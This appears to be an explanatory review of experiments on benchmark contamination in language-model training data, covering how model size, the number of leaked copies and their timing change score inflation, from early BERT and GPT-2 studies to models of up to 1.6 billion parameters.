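# When test data in training raises a language model's score: model size, number of repetitions and timing

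## What contamination is and how its effect on a score is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model, count the correct answers and treat the score as a measure of what the model can do. In doing so, they assume that the questions are new to the model. Often they are not, because language models are trained on very large collections of text, most of it from the web, where benchmarks also circulate. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items in a model's training data.

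Score inflation is the part of a benchmark score that exists only because the model saw the test items. A model that answers 60% of a benchmark correctly, and would have answered 50% without the leak, shows score inflation of 10 percentage points. But a leak can also leave the score unchanged. To find out when a leak raises the score, several research groups have planted test items in training data and varied the size of the model, the number of times it saw each item (the repetitions), and the point in training at which it saw them. Knowing this matters most for released models, whose developers seldom publish the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes released models that, given one test question, wrote out other questions from the same test set with their answers, in one case reproducing even a typing error.

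### Tokens, parameters and the length of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. Training changes the parameters slightly after each batch of text to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The loss on a passage is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

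Most of this happens in pretraining, the long first stage on general text. In post-training, which follows, the model learns from example answers during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). During reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and a reward signal makes the good ones more likely.

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the best balance and used it to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training at that ratio is called compute-optimal, or "1x Chinchilla", and 5x Chinchilla means five times as many tokens per parameter. Most recent models are trained on well over the compute-optimal number of tokens, a practice called overtraining, partly because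 a small model trained for longer needs less computing power to run than a larger one. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) puts OLMo-7B at 17.5x Chinchilla and Llama 3 70B at over 10x.

### What can leak

A test question may leak into the training data alone, with its answer, or reworded. Bordt and colleagues searched a web corpus for questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science, and found one that had leaked without its answer. A page contained, word for word, a question about the best material for insulating an icehouse and all four answer options, but nothing in the passage marked "foam blocks" as correct. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, many of the overlaps were with the passage, which is the same whichever answer is correct. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 55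 billion tokens of web text. Only 2 to 3% of test items shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 consecutive units of text) with the corpus, and the matches came mostly from source pages such as WikiHow and seldom from answer keys. A count of overlaps is therefore a poor measure of how many answers the model could have learned.

The effect of leaking reworded test questions is harder to judge. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained over 20 percentage points after training on rephrased test questions. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) put paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Those models answered the original questions no better than chance. The two results need not conflict, because the Llama 2 model was already finished when it was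 trained on the rephrased questions, while the *HUBBLE* paraphrases were scattered through 100 billion tokens of general text. Most of the controlled experiments avoid this complication by leaking the exact text on which they later test the model.

### A trace in the model and a higher score

Memorization here means any measurable trace that a training text leaves in the model, whether or not it raises a score. Lower loss is the most sensitive trace. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text that contained copies of the 5,000-problem test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A single copy lowered the loss on those problems, but models trained on up to ten copies solved hardly more of them than models trained on none. Magar and Schwartz had already shown in 2022, with older models, that a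 model can memorize a test item without doing better on it.

A leak can lower the loss on a multiple-choice question without changing the score. Suppose that a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong option 30%. A leak that raises the right option to 28% lowers the loss considerably, but the model still answers incorrectly. If the right option was already ahead, the leak also lowers the loss without affecting the score. Score inflation comes only from items that the model would otherwise have missed and for which the leak was strong enough to change the answer. An easy test has few such items. Wei and colleagues leaked a metaphor test called MUNCH, on which their uncontaminated models already scored above 96%, and they used the loss because accuracy could hardly rise any further.

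### Isolating the effect of the leak

Score inflation is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would have reached if the test data had not leaked into its training. Nobody can measure the second score, so experimenters estimate it in two ways.

One way to measure the effect of contamination is to compare accuracy on leaked questions with accuracy on held-out questions from the same benchmark, which are kept out of training. Bordt and colleagues pooled seven multiple-choice benchmarks, held out 10,000 questions and inserted other groups of questions into the training data between 4 and 144 times. Accuracy on a leaked group minus accuracy on the held-out group estimates the inflation. Because the groups were repeated different numbers of times, one trained model was enough to estimate the inflation for each number of repetitions.

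The alternative is to compare the contaminated model with a clean one, trained in the same way but without the leaked items. Both models answer the same questions, and the experimenter subtracts the clean model's score from the contaminated model's. Schaeffer and colleagues used this design, training a separate model for each number of copies they tested, from 0 to 3,162. They consider the held-out design less resource-intensive but messier. The clean-model design gave them more control but limited scale. Their largest model has 344 million parameters, compared with 1.6 billion for the largest that Bordt and colleagues trained from scratch.

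Comparing items within one model cancels out the quirks of the training run, but not differences between the items. If the leaked questions happen to be easier, the higher scores this produces will be mistaken for inflation. Randomly assigning questions to the leaked and held-out groups before training solves this, and Braun (2026) argues in *Excess Separability* that no other method makes the two groups exactly comparable. Even with random assignment, when accuracy is near 50%, a comparison of 2,000 leaked questions with 10,000 held-out ones has a 90% margin of error of about 2 points in either direction. Bordt and colleagues tried inserting questions only once, found differences of one or two points, and left that condition out because they could not tell such differences from noise.

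Developers who check a finished model cannot randomly choose which test items enter the training data. Instead, they search that data for overlaps with the benchmark and compare the model's scores on the overlapping ("dirty") items and the remaining ("clean") ones. *HRM-Text* (2026), which presents a small language model, shows that the result can depend on how long a match must be to count as an overlap. On the reading test DROP, the 1-billion-parameter version showed a statistically significant sign of contamination when the developers searched for matching runs of 13 tokens, but not when they required 20. The comparison can also mislead because questions built from much-copied web text may be easier or harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to the leak.

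Near-duplicate questions cause a different error, which is to make the estimate of inflation too low. If one question leaks and its near-duplicate is in the held-out group, the held-out score rises too. Every benchmark that Bordt and colleagues examined contained questions that nearly repeat one another, or questions whose text gives away the answer to another. PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, asks twice how to close a cabinet; one answer is to push the door shut and the other is to shut the door. Bordt and colleagues removed near-duplicates by fuzzy text matching, then checked whether leaked questions still raised the held-out score. They hardly did. A heavily contaminated model, which scored over 97% on leaked questions, scored 42.2% on 10,000 held-out ones, compared with 41.9% for a clean model. Wei and colleagues' duplicate check failed on ELLie, a small test of incomplete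 sentences, because it missed that many items share their first sentence. Their clean models scored near zero on ELLie, while their contaminated models scored above 50% even on items that had never entered the training data. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie was of no use for part of their study.

Only a comparison with a clean twin, an otherwise identical model trained without the leaked items, could expose that failure. Within the contaminated model, the held-out items would just have looked easy. Comparison with a twin also captures a less obvious benefit of contamination. If leaked items teach the model the test's format, its scores rise on all items, and comparing leaked with held-out items within one model subtracts that gain.

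The weakness of comparing twins is that their scores can differ because of run-to-run variation rather than the leak. Wei and colleagues did not leak the pronoun test WSC to the HUBBLE models, yet the contaminated 1-billion-parameter model scored 5 points below its twin on it after 100 billion training tokens and 4 points above after 500 billion. They did leak WinoGrande, a related test, but an effect of that leak would be unlikely to change sign, so noise is the more likely explanation. Training several models for each setting would measure the noise directly, but it would multiply the computation needed. Schaeffer and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and number of copies, so their design can establish a jump from a score near zero to one near perfect, but not a difference of two or three points.

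### Choosing an answer and writing one

Experimenters score models in two ways. In the first, the model chooses among given answers without generating any text. The evaluation program appends each option to the question, adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the option's tokens, and often divides by the number of tokens so that long options aren't penalized. The option with the highest result counts as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 50% with two options and 25% with four, which limits how much contamination can raise a score. In the main experiments of Bordt and colleagues, the compute-optimal models scored between 42 and 52% on held-out questions, so contamination could add at most 48 to 58 percentage points.

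In the second method, the model writes out an answer and a program checks it against a reference text or, for MATH, tests whether the final result is mathematically equivalent to the correct one. Guessing almost never succeeds. It is also harder for a leak to raise the score, because the model has to reproduce every token of a memorized solution. In a four-option question, the memorized answer only has to be more probable than the other three, and it is often a few tokens long. If the model gives each correct next token of a written solution a probability of 99% and samples tokens according to their probabilities, it completes a 200-token solution without an error in only about 13% of attempts (0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times). Always choosing the most likely token avoids this loss, so the measured inflation for written answers depends on how the experimenter has the model choose tokens.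 The same leak can therefore produce large inflation under one method of scoring and none under the other.

### Why the three conditions are hard to separate

Size, repetitions and timing sound like three dials that an experimenter could turn one at a time. In practice they are connected through the total amount of training text. The exposure share, which some papers call the dose, is the number of tokens of leaked test data divided by all training tokens:

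exposure share = (items × tokens per item × repetitions) ÷ training tokens

The amount of test data involved is small. For example, 10,000 benchmark questions of about 50 tokens each, inserted once, add 0.5 million tokens. A compute-optimal model with 774 million parameters trains on about 15.5 billion tokens, so the questions make up roughly 0.003% of its training data. Bordt and colleagues give this figure for one of their own models.

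If each question is inserted four times at random positions, the exposure share is 0.013%. On average, about 3.1 billion tokens lie between consecutive copies of a question, and as many between the last copy and the end of training. Training the same model at 5x Chinchilla with the same leak changes three things at once. The exposure share drops to 0.0026%, the average gap between copies grows to about 15.5 billion tokens, and the clean text after the last copy grows by the same amount, to about 15.5 billion tokens, which gives the model five times as much training in which to forget what it had learned. If score inflation shrinks, the experiment alone cannot show which change was responsible. Wei and colleagues note the same problem with their runs of 100 and 500 billion tokens, which contain identical leaks but differ in both the spacing and the relative frequency of the copies.

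Comparing models of different sizes raises a similar problem. If every model trains at the compute-optimal ratio, larger models train on more text, so the exposure share falls as size rises. One copy of the MATH test set, about 1.4 million tokens, is 0.2% of the training data for a model of 34 million parameters and 0.02% for one of 344 million. If every model trains on the same 7 billion tokens, the exposure share stays constant, but a model of 124 million parameters trains on almost three times its compute-optimal amount of text, while one of 1.6 billion trains on about a fifth of its compute-optimal amount.

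Timing is easier to isolate, though not perfectly. Wei and colleagues kept the model, the leaked items and the 100 billion training tokens the same, and inserted the items in only the first, second, third or last quarter of the run. This kept the exposure share and number of repetitions fixed while varying how much clean text followed the leak. But the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text can shift the parameters, also varied with the timing. It fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of these runs, so items leaked late had less clean text after them, but the model was also changing more slowly when they appeared.

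## The first controlled experiments, on BERT and GPT-2 models

The first two studies to run controlled experiments with leaked test items used small models and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) put test items in the training data of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They distinguished remembering a test item from scoring higher because of it, and produced the earliest evidence on the timing of leaks. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) leaked test items to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and compared leaks with and without the answers.

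### Memorization and exploitation in BERT

BERT learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. The training program hides 15% of the tokens in a passage. BERT then needs fine-tuning on labelled examples to do a task such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative ones. Magar and Schwartz measured the effect of leaked test data after each stage.

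They used three classification tasks. SST-2 and SST-5 ask for the sentiment of a sentence from a film review, with two and five possible labels, and SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task they randomly drew 1,000 training items, 1,000 test items to leak and 1,000 test items to hold out. The procedure was as follows:

1. Mix copies of the training items and the leaked test items into Wikipedia text. Each item consists of the sentence and its correct label, as in "I love it! 1".
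2. Pretrain BERT on the mixture, passing over it once.
3. Hide the label of each test item and let the model pick the most probable one. Accuracy on the leaked items minus accuracy on the held-out items is *memorization*.
4. Fine-tune the model on the same 1,000 training items and test it again. The same difference is now *exploitation*.

Exploitation is score inflation, estimated with held-out items. Memorization here is a stricter measure than a drop in loss, because an item counts as memorized only if the model ranks the correct label first. Magar and Schwartz treat this measure as a lower bound on what the model has retained.

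A model can memorize test items without exploiting them. After pretraining on 600 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 copies of the SST-5 items, BERT-base (the smaller version, with about 110 million parameters) showed 15 points of memorization and less than 1 point of exploitation. In the experiments that varied model size and the amount of Wikipedia text, exploitation never appeared when memorization was 10 points or less, and did not always appear when it was higher. A likely reason is that a fine-tuned BERT usually classifies through a new output layer instead of filling in the label as a missing word, so what it learned about filling in the label may not carry over.

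Exploitation also varied with the random seed used in fine-tuning. Two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were also among the three with the worst accuracy on held-out items. Magar and Schwartz interpret this as a trade-off between learning the task and using remembered labels.

### Copies, model size and the amount of other text

Memorization and exploitation both rose with the number of copies. With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of the SST-5 items, BERT-base reached 60 points of memorization and almost 40 of exploitation. However, BERT learns to predict a label only when the training program happens to hide it, so 100 copies give it only about 15 attempts on average. When Magar and Schwartz hid the labels more often, both measures rose. GPT-2 and its successors predict every token of every copy, so the same number of copies might well affect them more.

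In an appendix, Magar and Schwartz varied the number of training passes separately from the number of copies in the corpus. They continued pretraining the finished BERT-base on Wikipedia text with 10 copies of the leaked test data. One pass over this corpus produced 2.1 points of exploitation. Five passes produced 6.9, close to the 7.7 from a single pass over a corpus with 50 copies. Exploitation depends on the total number of times the model is trained on an item, so a count of duplicates in a training corpus can be misleading if the developer trained on that corpus more than once.

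In another test they increased the leaked test data and the Wikipedia text together, keeping the ratio between them at 1 to 10. Memorization still rose, so at least for memorization, the absolute number of repetitions matters as well as the share of leaked data.

The results on size are harder to interpret. With 100 copies, BERT-large (about 340 million parameters) memorized more than BERT-base at almost every amount of Wikipedia text. In BERT-base, exploitation was 2 to 6 points with little Wikipedia text and shrank as the text increased. In BERT-large, it appeared only at 300 million tokens and then grew, to between 2 and 4 points. Magar and Schwartz conclude that larger models benefit more from additional data.

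That may be so, but BERT-large was also badly undertrained. Its training failed to converge on 60 million tokens. On 150 million, it did worse than BERT-base on the held-out items of all three tasks, for example 70.5% against 74.8% on SST-2. Exploitation in BERT-large could have grown only because the model had by then learned enough language for fine-tuning to work. If so, it would be wrong to expect more clean text to increase inflation in large models generally.

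### Early and late leaks in BERT

To test timing, Magar and Schwartz trained BERT-base on 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 copies of the SST-5 items, placing all the copies in the first, middle or last third of the corpus. Exploitation was highest, at up to 17 points, when the copies were in the first third. It was lower when they were in the middle third and disappeared when they were in the last. Memorization, however, peaked when the copies were in the middle third and was still relatively high when they were in the last. Results on SST-2 and SNLI were similar.

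So after the late leak, the model could recall labels but did not use them. After the early leak, memorization was lower than exploitation, which means that the fine-tuned model benefited from labels that it often could not produce when asked to fill them in. Magar and Schwartz suggest that the model had an "implicit" memory of these labels, which their measure of memorization missed.

Exploitation rose most when the leak came early, whereas an early leak should raise the score least if later training erases what a model learned earlier. One cause is the learning rate. In these runs it rose during the first tenth of training and then fell steadily, so it averaged about four times as high in the first third as in the last. Magar and Schwartz repeated the experiment at a constant rate, about three times the previous average for the last third. Both measures then rose for the late leak. They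 concluded that the learning rate and the timing might both play a part, but did not measure how much each contributed.

Batch size, the number of passages the model processes before each parameter update, had a related effect. Smaller batches give each passage more influence on the parameters, and both memorization and exploitation rose as the batches shrank. With two passages per batch, memorization reached 49 points and exploitation 14.

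The model also had very little training time in which to forget the leaked items. Magar and Schwartz do not state how many tokens these items contained, but if a review sentence with its label takes about 25 tokens, 100 copies of 1,000 test items make 2.5 million. The leaked training items add another 2.5 million, bringing the whole corpus to about 65 million tokens. If the leak comes in the first third, only about 43 million tokens follow it. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of a leak's timing within a very short run, but only weak evidence about runs of billions or trillions of tokens.

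### Leaking the question or the question with its answer

Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. This is roughly the compute-optimal amount. They leaked four benchmarks into the training data: SST-2, MMLU, the reading test SQuAD, and CNN/Daily Mail, in which the model summarizes news articles. In one version of the corpus, they added only the input text, which for MMLU included the answer options. In the other, they added the input, the evaluation prompt and the correct answer. They compared the contaminated models with otherwise identical models trained without the leaked data, training each version three times with different random seeds.

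F1 and ROUGE-1 both measure the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average scores after a single copy were as follows.

| Benchmark and measure | No leak | Input only | Input with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy (%) | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |
| MMLU, accuracy (%) | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |
| SQuAD, F1 | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |

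On the two tasks in which the model writes its answer, leaking the inputs with their answers raised scores more than leaking the inputs alone. The gain on SQuAD was 2.4 points with answers and 0.7 without, and the gain in ROUGE-1 for the summaries was 4.0 points with answers and 2.1 without. Automatic ratings of the summaries were more mixed for the input-only leak, with coherence and relevance slightly lower than without any leak.

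*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes the study as showing a clear boost on all tasks, which overstates the multiple-choice results. On MMLU, the largest gain was 0.26 percentage points, or about 37 of 14,042 questions, and all three scores are close to the 22.9% that a model would get by always answering "A". This model could not do MMLU, even after training on one copy of the answers.

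The SST-2 result is no more reliable. On the items that Jiang and colleagues used, always answering "positive" would score 55.8%, more than any of the three versions achieved, and always answering "negative" would score 44.2%. A leak could add more than 11 points by shifting the model's preference from one word to the other, even if the model remembered none of the reviews. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the input-only leak led because sentiment depends mostly on understanding the text, and that prompts and labels may add noise. But in their own breakdown by prompt, the leak with the answer scored higher. Averaged over the ten prompts listed there, accuracy was 43.9% without a leak, 49.8% with the input alone and 52.0% with the answer.

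Only the SQuAD and summarization results are real evidence that including the answers matters, and even there the cause is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues leaked every item of each test. Training on eleven thousand articles, each followed by the evaluation prompt and a good summary, can also teach a model to summarize better in general. Without held-out articles, nobody can separate that effect from the effect of remembering particular items.

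### Repeated copies and the fall at high counts

Jiang and colleagues then varied the number of copies up to 20. They published the scores for more than one copy only as curves. On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores rose with repetition at first and began to fall at around 10 copies. At 20 copies, some were lower than those of the model trained without the leaked data. For the summaries, ROUGE kept rising, while the automatic quality ratings rose and then fell. Jiang and colleagues call this rise and fall U-shaped, but it is an inverted U.

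Several results cast doubt on whether repetition itself lowers scores. On two of the three benchmarks where scores fell, GPT-2-small did no better than if it had always given the same answer, so changes in its scores there may reflect little more than a change in which label it gives most often. ROUGE scores, where the leaked answers had the clearest effect, did not decline. A fifth dataset, the news classification test AG News, did not fit the pattern either. Its lowest score came at three copies, and the leaks brought no significant gain at any number of copies. Jiang and colleagues suspect that AG News material was already in their supposedly clean corpus. Bordt and colleagues, who later varied the same conditions in larger experiments, found that inflation only increased with repetition.

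Jiang and colleagues also left out the token counts of the leaked items, so the items' share of the training data in these runs has to be estimated. Assuming about 100 tokens per MMLU question, one copy of the test is 0.04% of the training data and 20 copies are about 0.8%. Assuming 900 tokens per CNN/Daily Mail news article, one copy of those items is 0.3% and 20 copies are around 6%.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a larger model, GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), on 19.8 billion tokens with 60 copies of the test data and its answers, the same share of the training data as 10 copies in the smaller runs. ROUGE-1 rose from 27.5 to 28.4 and MMLU accuracy from 22.9% to 23.9%. They take this as a sign that contamination remains a concern in larger corpora. But a single copy had raised ROUGE-1 four times as much in GPT-2-small. The reason is unclear, because the large model also had a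 learning rate five times lower and batches four times larger, and Magar and Schwartz had already found that larger batches weaken the effect of a leak. Jiang and colleagues also trained only one large model per condition.

They also tested whether searches for overlapping text find the contamination that affects scores. They removed the documents flagged by such searches from the original corpus and retrained GPT-2-small. Scores followed no consistent pattern, and in some cases they stayed about the same after more than 30% of the tokens were removed. Many of the flagged documents seem not to have helped the model on the test.

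### Limits of small models and short runs

Magar and Schwartz warned that some of their results might not hold for larger models trained on more data. Their BERT-base saw 60 million tokens in most experiments, about half a token per parameter, and at most 600 million. That is far below the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter, although the rule comes from next-token models and is only a rough guide for BERT. After the same fine-tuning, the released BERT-base scored 87% on held-out SST-2 items, compared with 72 to 77% for their versions. Jiang and colleagues came close to the compute-optimal amount but did not go beyond it, so neither study could test how overtraining changes the effect of leaked test data.

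The leaked test data also made up a far larger share of the training data than it probably would in an accidental leak. At an estimated 25 tokens per item, 100 copies of the SST-5 test items were nearly 4% of the training data in the short BERT runs. That is more than a thousand times the 0.003% that Bordt and colleagues give for a single copy of their questions. The exploitation of almost 40 points came from 200 copies.

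Magar and Schwartz measured exploitation in BERT by fine-tuning the model on the benchmark's training items, which they had leaked along with the test items, and then scoring it. Evaluators now rarely test large models this way and mostly put the questions directly to the finished model. Memorization is the BERT measure closest to this practice, because the model supplies the label without fine-tuning on the task. It was also the measure that stayed relatively high when the leak came late.

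## Size and repetition in models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters

The BERT and GPT-2 experiments did not show what happens when the model and its training text both grow. Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million, 350 million, 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 40 billion tokens, and inserted benchmark questions into the training data. The models follow the architecture and training settings of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. The training text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational content.

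### Planting the questions

Bordt and colleagues took their questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. HellaSwag (in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a short description), PIQA, MMLU and WinoGrande each supply about a fifth of the pool. The rest comes from BoolQ, ARC-Easy and Social IQa (a test of reasoning about social situations). Removing near-duplicates eliminated 29,756 of Social IQa's 33,410 questions and left about 44,000 in the pool. They divided these into groups of 2,000 to 10,000, each with the same mix of benchmarks, and kept one group of 10,000 out of the training data.

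They inserted the other groups 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. In preliminary runs, these counts had covered the range from a statistically significant effect to complete overfitting. The paper's methods section gives the third count as 36, but the results and the accuracy table give 32. The difference hardly affects the conclusions, but it matters to anyone fitting a curve to the data.

Each copy consists of a question and its correct answer, placed at a random position and separated from the surrounding text by end-of-document markers. Training on these copies raised the probability that determines the score on a multiple-choice question. Leaking the question alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

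Most of the 44,000 questions had no significant overlap with FineWeb-Edu, but some from BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy already appeared in it almost or entirely word for word, usually fewer than ten times in 100 billion tokens. Bordt and colleagues left these passages in, so "four copies" means four added to any already there. The passages could affect leaked and held-out questions alike, so comparing the two groups still measures the effect of the added copies.

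### More parameters, the same text

In the first series of runs, every model trained on 7 billion tokens. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in the 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The gain also rose with the number of copies. In the 350-million-parameter model, it was 11 points after 4 copies, 25 after 12, 44 after 32 (or 36) and 51 after 144.

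These gains do not grow in proportion to the number of copies. Going from 4 to 12 copies added 14 points and going from 12 to 32 or 36 added 19, but going to 144 added only about 6. By then the model answered nearly all the leaked questions correctly, so more copies could not help much.

The fourfold difference between the smallest and the largest model in the first series may not be due to size. With 7 billion tokens, the largest model was undertrained and the smallest overtrained, which may be why the largest gained more. The runs in which Bordt and colleagues increased model size and training text together help to separate these two explanations.

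### More text, the same model

In the second series, Bordt and colleagues kept the model at 124 million parameters and trained it for longer. At 2x Chinchilla, or about 5 billion tokens, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15x Chinchilla, or about 37 billion tokens, they could no longer distinguish accuracy on the leaked questions from accuracy on the held-out ones.

Both runs had the same number of copies, but the average distance between copies grew from about 0.4 to 2.9 billion tokens. Bordt and colleagues attribute the effect's disappearance to forgetting, which they tested in separate experiments. It is therefore hard to infer much about inflation from the number of copies without also knowing the length of the training.

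Bordt and colleagues describe the decline with more text as monotone, meaning that inflation never rises as the text increases. But in their accuracy table, 12 copies added 14.7 points to the same model at 1x Chinchilla, less than the 18 points at 2x. The difference of about three points may be noise. It could also be real, because a shorter run places more of the copies in the earliest phase of training, and Bordt and colleagues cite evidence that models forget examples faster if they are trained on them before learning much about language. Either way, the evidence for a decline comes from the longer runs.

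### More parameters and more text together

Larger models usually train on more text, so the two effects oppose each other. In the third series, Bordt and colleagues trained each model on its compute-optimal amount, from about 2.5 billion tokens for the smallest to about 32 billion for the largest. The paper's table labels the third model 760M, but its text gives the size as 774 million parameters. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

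| Questions | 124M | 350M | 774M | 1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 42.22 | 44.72 | 49.16 | 52.06 |
| 4 copies | 48.14 | 55.69 | 64.76 | 67.61 |
| 12 copies | 56.92 | 69.90 | 81.30 | 82.32 |
| 32 or 36 copies | 80.70 | 89.20 | 92.95 | 91.85 |
| 144 copies | 96.45 | 95.50 | 96.05 | 95.40 |

Random guessing would score about 37% on this mix of questions, which have two to four options each. Without a leak, the smallest model scored about 5 points above chance and the largest about 15. After training on 12 copies of the leaked questions, the largest model answered more than 80% of them correctly.

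Undertraining is unlikely to explain the whole effect of size in this series, because all four models had about 20 tokens per parameter. Four copies still added 5.9 points to the smallest model's score and 15.6 to the largest's. The largest model gained more even though its exposure share was about 13 times lower, which should have weakened the effect of the leak. Its learning rate was probably lower too, since the GPT-3 settings reduce the rate as models get larger, and that should also have reduced the gain.

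However, Bordt and colleagues found no clear, consistent increase or decrease in inflation across the four model sizes. With 4 copies, inflation rose up to 774 million parameters and then stayed the same. With 32 or 36 copies, it was highest in the 350-million-parameter model. With 144 copies, it fell with each increase in size, from 54.2 points in the smallest model to 43.3 in the largest. Schaeffer and colleagues summarize the study as showing that performance scales predictably with size and repetition. That fairly describes the first series, but inflation in the third series is harder to predict.

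### Less room for improvement in larger models

Much of the irregularity comes from measuring inflation in percentage points. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already answers more questions correctly has less to gain from a leak. To allow for this, one can divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

share of possible gain = (accuracy on leaked items − accuracy on held-out items) ÷ (100 − accuracy on held-out items)

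The 124-million-parameter model scored 42.22% on held-out questions, so a leak could add at most 57.78 points. Four copies raised the score to 48.14%, a gain of 5.92 points, or about 10% of the possible gain. The 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52.06% and could gain at most 47.94 points. Four copies raised its score to 67.61%, a gain of 15.55 points, or about 32% of the possible gain.

The next table gives the gain in points for each compute-optimal model, calculated from the accuracies above, with the share of the possible gain in brackets.

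| Questions | 124M | 350M | 774M | 1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 copies | 5.9 (10%) | 11.0 (20%) | 15.6 (31%) | 15.6 (32%) |
| 12 copies | 14.7 (25%) | 25.2 (46%) | 32.1 (63%) | 30.3 (63%) |
| 32 or 36 copies | 38.5 (67%) | 44.5 (80%) | 43.8 (86%) | 39.8 (83%) |
| 144 copies | 54.2 (94%) | 50.8 (92%) | 46.9 (92%) | 43.3 (90%) |

At 144 copies, all four models scored between 95 and 97% on the leaked questions. The smallest model gained almost 11 points more than the largest, but nearly 10 of those points come from its lower score on held-out questions rather than from better memorization. Comparing the models' inflation in points would therefore rank them by how poorly they did without the leak.

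The pattern is clearer in the shares. With up to 32 or 36 copies, they rise with model size as far as 774 million parameters. With 144 copies, size makes almost no difference, because even the smallest model has been trained on the questions often enough. Size therefore matters most when there are few copies, which is also more likely in an accidental leak.

The effect of 4 or 12 copies stops growing between 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The ceiling does not explain this, since both models were still far below 100% at 4 copies. A possible reason is that the training text doubled along with the model, which put the copies farther apart and left more clean text after the last one. When the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on only 7 billion tokens, the same four copies added 20 points. But each result seems to come from a single training run, and the plateau from just two models.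 Slides from an August 2025 talk still list the behaviour of larger models among Bordt and colleagues' open questions. Wei and colleagues later varied the number of copies in models with 8 billion parameters.

Even the share of the possible gain may understate how much more the largest model retained than the smallest. The questions the largest model misses are probably harder, on average, than those the smallest model misses, so a leak may have to change the probabilities more to correct the answer.

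### The effect of a single copy

Bordt and colleagues estimate that, in compute-optimal training, a single copy of a question can raise accuracy on it by up to 3 points. They base this on the 774-million-parameter model, in which four copies added 15.6 points, but they do not show the calculation. Dividing 15.6 by four gives 3.9, so they appear to have rounded down to be cautious.

The estimate is an extrapolation, because no published result for that model comes from questions inserted only once. It assumes that the first copy adds about as much as each of the next three. The first copy could well add less, because one copy may not be enough to change an answer that four would change.

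The first copy could also add more than the average. In the 774-million-parameter model, the gain per copy was 3.9 points with 4 copies, 2.7 with 12 and 0.3 with 144. If the same trend holds below four copies, a single copy would add more than 3.9 points. But part of the decline comes from the ceiling on scores, which matters much less at such low counts.

The smallest model provides a weak check on the estimate. Four copies raised its score by 5.9 points, or about 1.5 per copy. The preliminary runs with single copies showed similar differences of one or two points, but differences that small are also compatible with no effect. In the 774-million-parameter model, an effect of 3 points would exceed the margin of error for a group of 2,000 questions, so that run could have tested the estimate directly if it had included a group of questions inserted once.

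Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, did measure the effect of training on a passage at one point in the run, although they measured the probability of the text and not a benchmark score. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data in order, together with many intermediate versions of each model. For each batch of text they studied, the method has three steps:

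1. Record how the log-probability of the text changes from just before the model trains on it to some later point.
2. Record the change over the same period for held-out text.
3. Subtract the second change from the first, which removes the general improvement that the model would have made anyway.

Lesci and colleagues found that the remaining effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. This supports the idea that larger models also retain more from a single copy. It does not confirm the 3-point figure, which refers to the score.

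### Verbatim memorization in larger models

Researchers had found that model size and repetition increase memorization before Bordt and colleagues measured how these affect scores. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known results in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a passage extractable if a model that always chooses the most likely next token reproduces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in the training data.

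The main experiment in "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" used GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. It drew roughly 500,000 sequences of 50 to 500 tokens from the Pile, chosen so that both rare and heavily duplicated text was well represented. Each model was given all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence, and the test was whether it reproduced those 50 tokens exactly.

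The proportion of extractable sequences rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase, and the four models fitted this trend almost perfectly. The proportion also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of duplicates. The models seldom reproduced text that occurred only a few times in the training data.

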